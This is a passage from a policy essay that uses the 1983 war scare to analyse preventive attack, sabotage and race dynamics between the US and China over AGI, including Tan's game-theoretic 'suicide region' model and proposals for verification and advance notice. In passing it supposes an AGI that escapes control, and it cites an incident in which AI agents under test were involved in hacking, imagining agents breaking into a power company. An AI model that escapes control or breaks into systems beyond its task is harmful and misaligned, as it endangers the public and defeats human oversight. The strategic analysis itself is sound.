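*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines which conditions would tempt a state to attack before a rival's AGI changed the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues cite it in support of the main objection to the precedent, which is that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, which Burdette wrote with Mueller and two others, argues that AI will probably not cause a major war. Mueller also suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first,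 steal what they could and put it to better use, which they could not do if they bombed the laboratories.

### What has changed since 1983

AI progress is harder to measure than missiles were to count, because the most important advances may lie in data and private software. Kreps argues that states assume the worst when they cannot tell what a rival has, which makes the present more dangerous than 1983. But a government that cannot measure a rival's progress also cannot tell when its last chance to attack has come, which makes a deliberate attack harder to justify and may prolong the fear. The difference between the two cases is also smaller than it first appears, because satellites can see large data centres, and in 1983 an exact count of missiles did not settle whether they could reach Moscow.

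The time available to decide has changed more. A Soviet leader who believed that Pershing IIs were on their way would have had about ten minutes. A Chinese leader who believed that an American company was close to superintelligence would have months or perhaps years. Launch on warning does not help against a research project, so fear would more likely lead to sabotage or a preventive attack. Mueller lists data centres, power stations, chip factories and researchers as possible targets.

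Sabotage is tempting because it would bring smaller losses than war. With the invented losses used earlier, a leader who expects to lose 40 by falling behind would not start a nuclear war and lose 80, but might accept losing 10 through sabotage, even without expecting an attack. With these numbers, sabotage is worth trying only if it has a better than one-in-four chance of preventing the loss of 40. A cyberattack that delayed a laboratory for a few weeks would probably not have that good a chance.

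The longer timescale therefore makes an accidental nuclear war less likely and covert attacks more likely. But covert attacks could start a crisis in which leaders again had only minutes to decide. A laboratory that lost a training run to an ordinary fault might blame a foreign government, just as an analyst with the KGB's checklist might have taken an ordinary blood drive for a sign of war preparations. Rendall and colleagues also warn that military AI could leave less time for decisions, and that a state losing ground might let machines decide whether to launch. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

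The most important speakers in 1983 were a president and his officials, but many of today's are company executives with products to sell, which gives China good reason to discount what they say. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed almost the whole story of a race with China to superintelligence. They also note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that planned to disarm China would be unlikely to allow this, so the decision is better evidence of American intentions than an executive's essay. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory.

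Having many speakers also creates risks. Kreps thinks that company-led development could weaken the signals governments send and allow a corporate misstep to cause an escalation that no government intended. The White House could disown Richard Pipes when he spoke out of turn in 1981 because he worked for it, but it cannot do the same with a company executive.

The language about AGI is also more explicit than Reagan's. His directive called for the United States to prevail if an enemy had already attacked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, define a decisive strategic advantage as a lead big enough for "complete world domination", whether or not an enemy attacks first. A rival therefore needs fewer inferences to read the language as a threat. But the capability is more remote. The Pershing II was a working missile, while nobody has built an AI that can disarm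 a nuclear power, and second-strike forces still exist.

On balance, this makes fear of coercion, or of a future first-strike capability, more likely than fear of an imminent attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out arguments for and against the premise that China expects superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. It counts either the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power as near-total disempowerment. China could lose its great-power status without any fighting, so a Chinese leader could be badly frightened by an American lead without expecting a war.

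### A race in which waiting is no safer

Soviet leaders could afford to wait in November 1983, because if no attack came they had lost nothing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race to AGI in which waiting offers no such safety. Two states compete to deploy AGI. It works as intended with probability π, and the winner then collects a prize V. Otherwise it escapes control and costs both states D. The state that deploys first also pays I for building it. If the loser gets none of the prize, the payoffs are

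deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a disaster is the same whichever state deploys first, so it cancels out of the comparison. Deploying first looks better whenever V is greater than I/π, however bad the disaster would be. Suppose that π, the chance of avoiding disaster, is 0.8, the prize V is worth 100, the cost of building I is 10, and a disaster is worth −400. Deploying first is then worth −10, and letting the rival do it is worth −80, so a rational state would deploy even though it expected a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

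Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. If each side has a credible second strike, a state that does not attack survives, so waiting is worth about zero. The more destructive a war would be, the less willing a state then is to strike. If Tan's assumptions held, Soviet restraint in 1983 would be a poor guide to an AGI race, because leaders could no longer protect themselves by holding back.

The result depends on the assumption that the winner takes everything and the loser has no second strike. Fearon's argument, if correct, weakens that assumption, because a loser with nuclear weapons could refuse to be ruled. In Tan's model, this amounts to letting the loser keep part of the prize. If the loser kept 40 per cent, the prize would have to be worth 62.5 instead of 12.5 before rushing made sense. If the two sides shared it equally, neither would rush, which is why Tan recommends sharing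 it. But nuclear weapons cannot protect anyone from an AI that has escaped control, so deterrence removes only part of the pressure to rush.

Tan also assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys. If the rival might also wait, the severity of a disaster matters again. The table uses the same invented numbers and shows how large the prize must be for deploying first to look better.

| Chance that the rival also holds back | Disaster costs 400 | Disaster costs 4,000 |
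|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 62.5 | 512.5 |
| 100% | 112.5 | 1,012.5 |

With a prize of 100 and a loss of 4,000 in a disaster, holding back is the better choice if a state thinks there is more than about a 9 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by treating the race as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained too. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets nothing. Holding back is then the better choice if the other side has more than a one in nine chance of holding back. They infer that an agreement could work without perfect inspectors.

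The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the race has already started. Tan points out that a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND covers the choice before a race begins. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from a disaster would outweigh what the first state stands to gain. Talk of a race matters here because it makes each side think the other is less likely to hold back, even if neither expects a military attack.

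A state has more reason to deploy AGI first if it believes its rival is careless. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of working as intended and its rival's only 75 per cent. If a disaster means a loss of 400, the state would deploy first even if the prize were worthless, just to keep the rival from doing so. Tan calls this incentive the saviour premium, and it gives the people most worried about safety a reason to hurry.

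### How much one disputed case can prove

Though it is only one case, RYAN shows that people in a nuclear state's intelligence service can take the possibility of an American attack seriously and organize hundreds of officers around it. An American official today therefore cannot dismiss the possibility of Chinese fear simply because the United States has no plan to attack, as Robert McFarlane was inclined to dismiss Soviet fear.

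The 1983 scare is weak evidence of how often talk of superiority makes a rival fear attack. People remember 1983 because it was alarming, and forget the many months of boasting that alarmed nobody. Suppose the chance of finding at least one episode like 1983 in four decades of Cold War was 95 per cent if such talk often caused fear of attack, and 60 per cent if it rarely did, because there was so much talk. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should then put 61 per cent on "often" after learning about 1983. Since historians dispute what Soviet leaders believed, the shift should be smaller still.

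The peaceful outcome also doesn't allow a confident estimate of how close nuclear war was that autumn. Peace would have been the likely result whether the danger was 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

The war scare is weakest as evidence about the effect of talk alone, because the talk came with a military buildup and other changes. To isolate that effect, a researcher would need cases in which a state boasted without building anything, and others in which it built quietly.

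### Lessons that hold on every account of 1983

Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared an attack, feared coercion or mostly staged their alarm, but some precautions make sense in all three cases and take little effort.

Governments can tell rivals about exercises and tests in advance. Warsaw Pact officers were calmer about Able Archer because it happened every year, though NATO's new procedures could still have worried an eavesdropper. The closest equivalent today may be a test of AI agents that goes wrong. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If agents under test broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident. They would be more likely to believe an American explanation if they already knew about the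 test. The channel for AI incidents that the US and China announced in September 2026 could carry advance notice of tests.

Notice has limits because an attacker could send a false one, and the KGB thought that an attack might come disguised as an exercise. Regular notices help more than a single one because they build a record that the other side can compare with each new event.

Governments and companies can also pair claims of advantage with limits that others can check. In 1983 Reagan said he did not seek superiority, and Andropov ignored him because the weapons were still coming. The 1987 treaty removed the Pershing II itself. A promise not to use AGI for domination would meet the same disbelief as Reagan's, so it needs to come with limits that others can observe.

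Researchers disagree about what a rival could check. Katzke and Futerman think that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. They suggest keeping its computers separate from military ones, so that inspectors would learn few military secrets. But they admit that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make this method fail. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less hopeful about AI in general, because its military and civilian forms are often identical. They propose that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognizable, for instance by using distinct hardware. In the same volume, Miles Brundage suggests accounting for how a country uses its computing power, so that little of it is left unexplained.

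These limits would not reassure a leader who feared coercion, because a state could use its lead for blackmail without breaking any of them. That leader would want a say in how the gains from AGI were shared, or proof that his own nuclear forces would remain safe. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A state can work on resilience alone, which is an advantage. China could make its submarines harder to find without trusting an American promise, although Washington might see this as a threat.

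Finally, before making a statement, officials can ask how a rival will read it, much as Marshall Shulman considered how Soviet readers would interpret American military writing. A White House speechwriter today could ask a specialist on the Chinese armed forces how a suspicious Chinese officer would interpret "whoever wins AI wins", and then add a sentence about what the United States would not do after winning.

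Asking the rival directly is also useful, but the answer may be exaggerated. Chinese diplomats who want Washington to lift its chip controls have a reason to sound alarmed, as Andropov did when he was campaigning against NATO's missiles. Asking several officials privately over the years, and comparing their answers with what China builds, would give a better answer than a single conversation at a summit.
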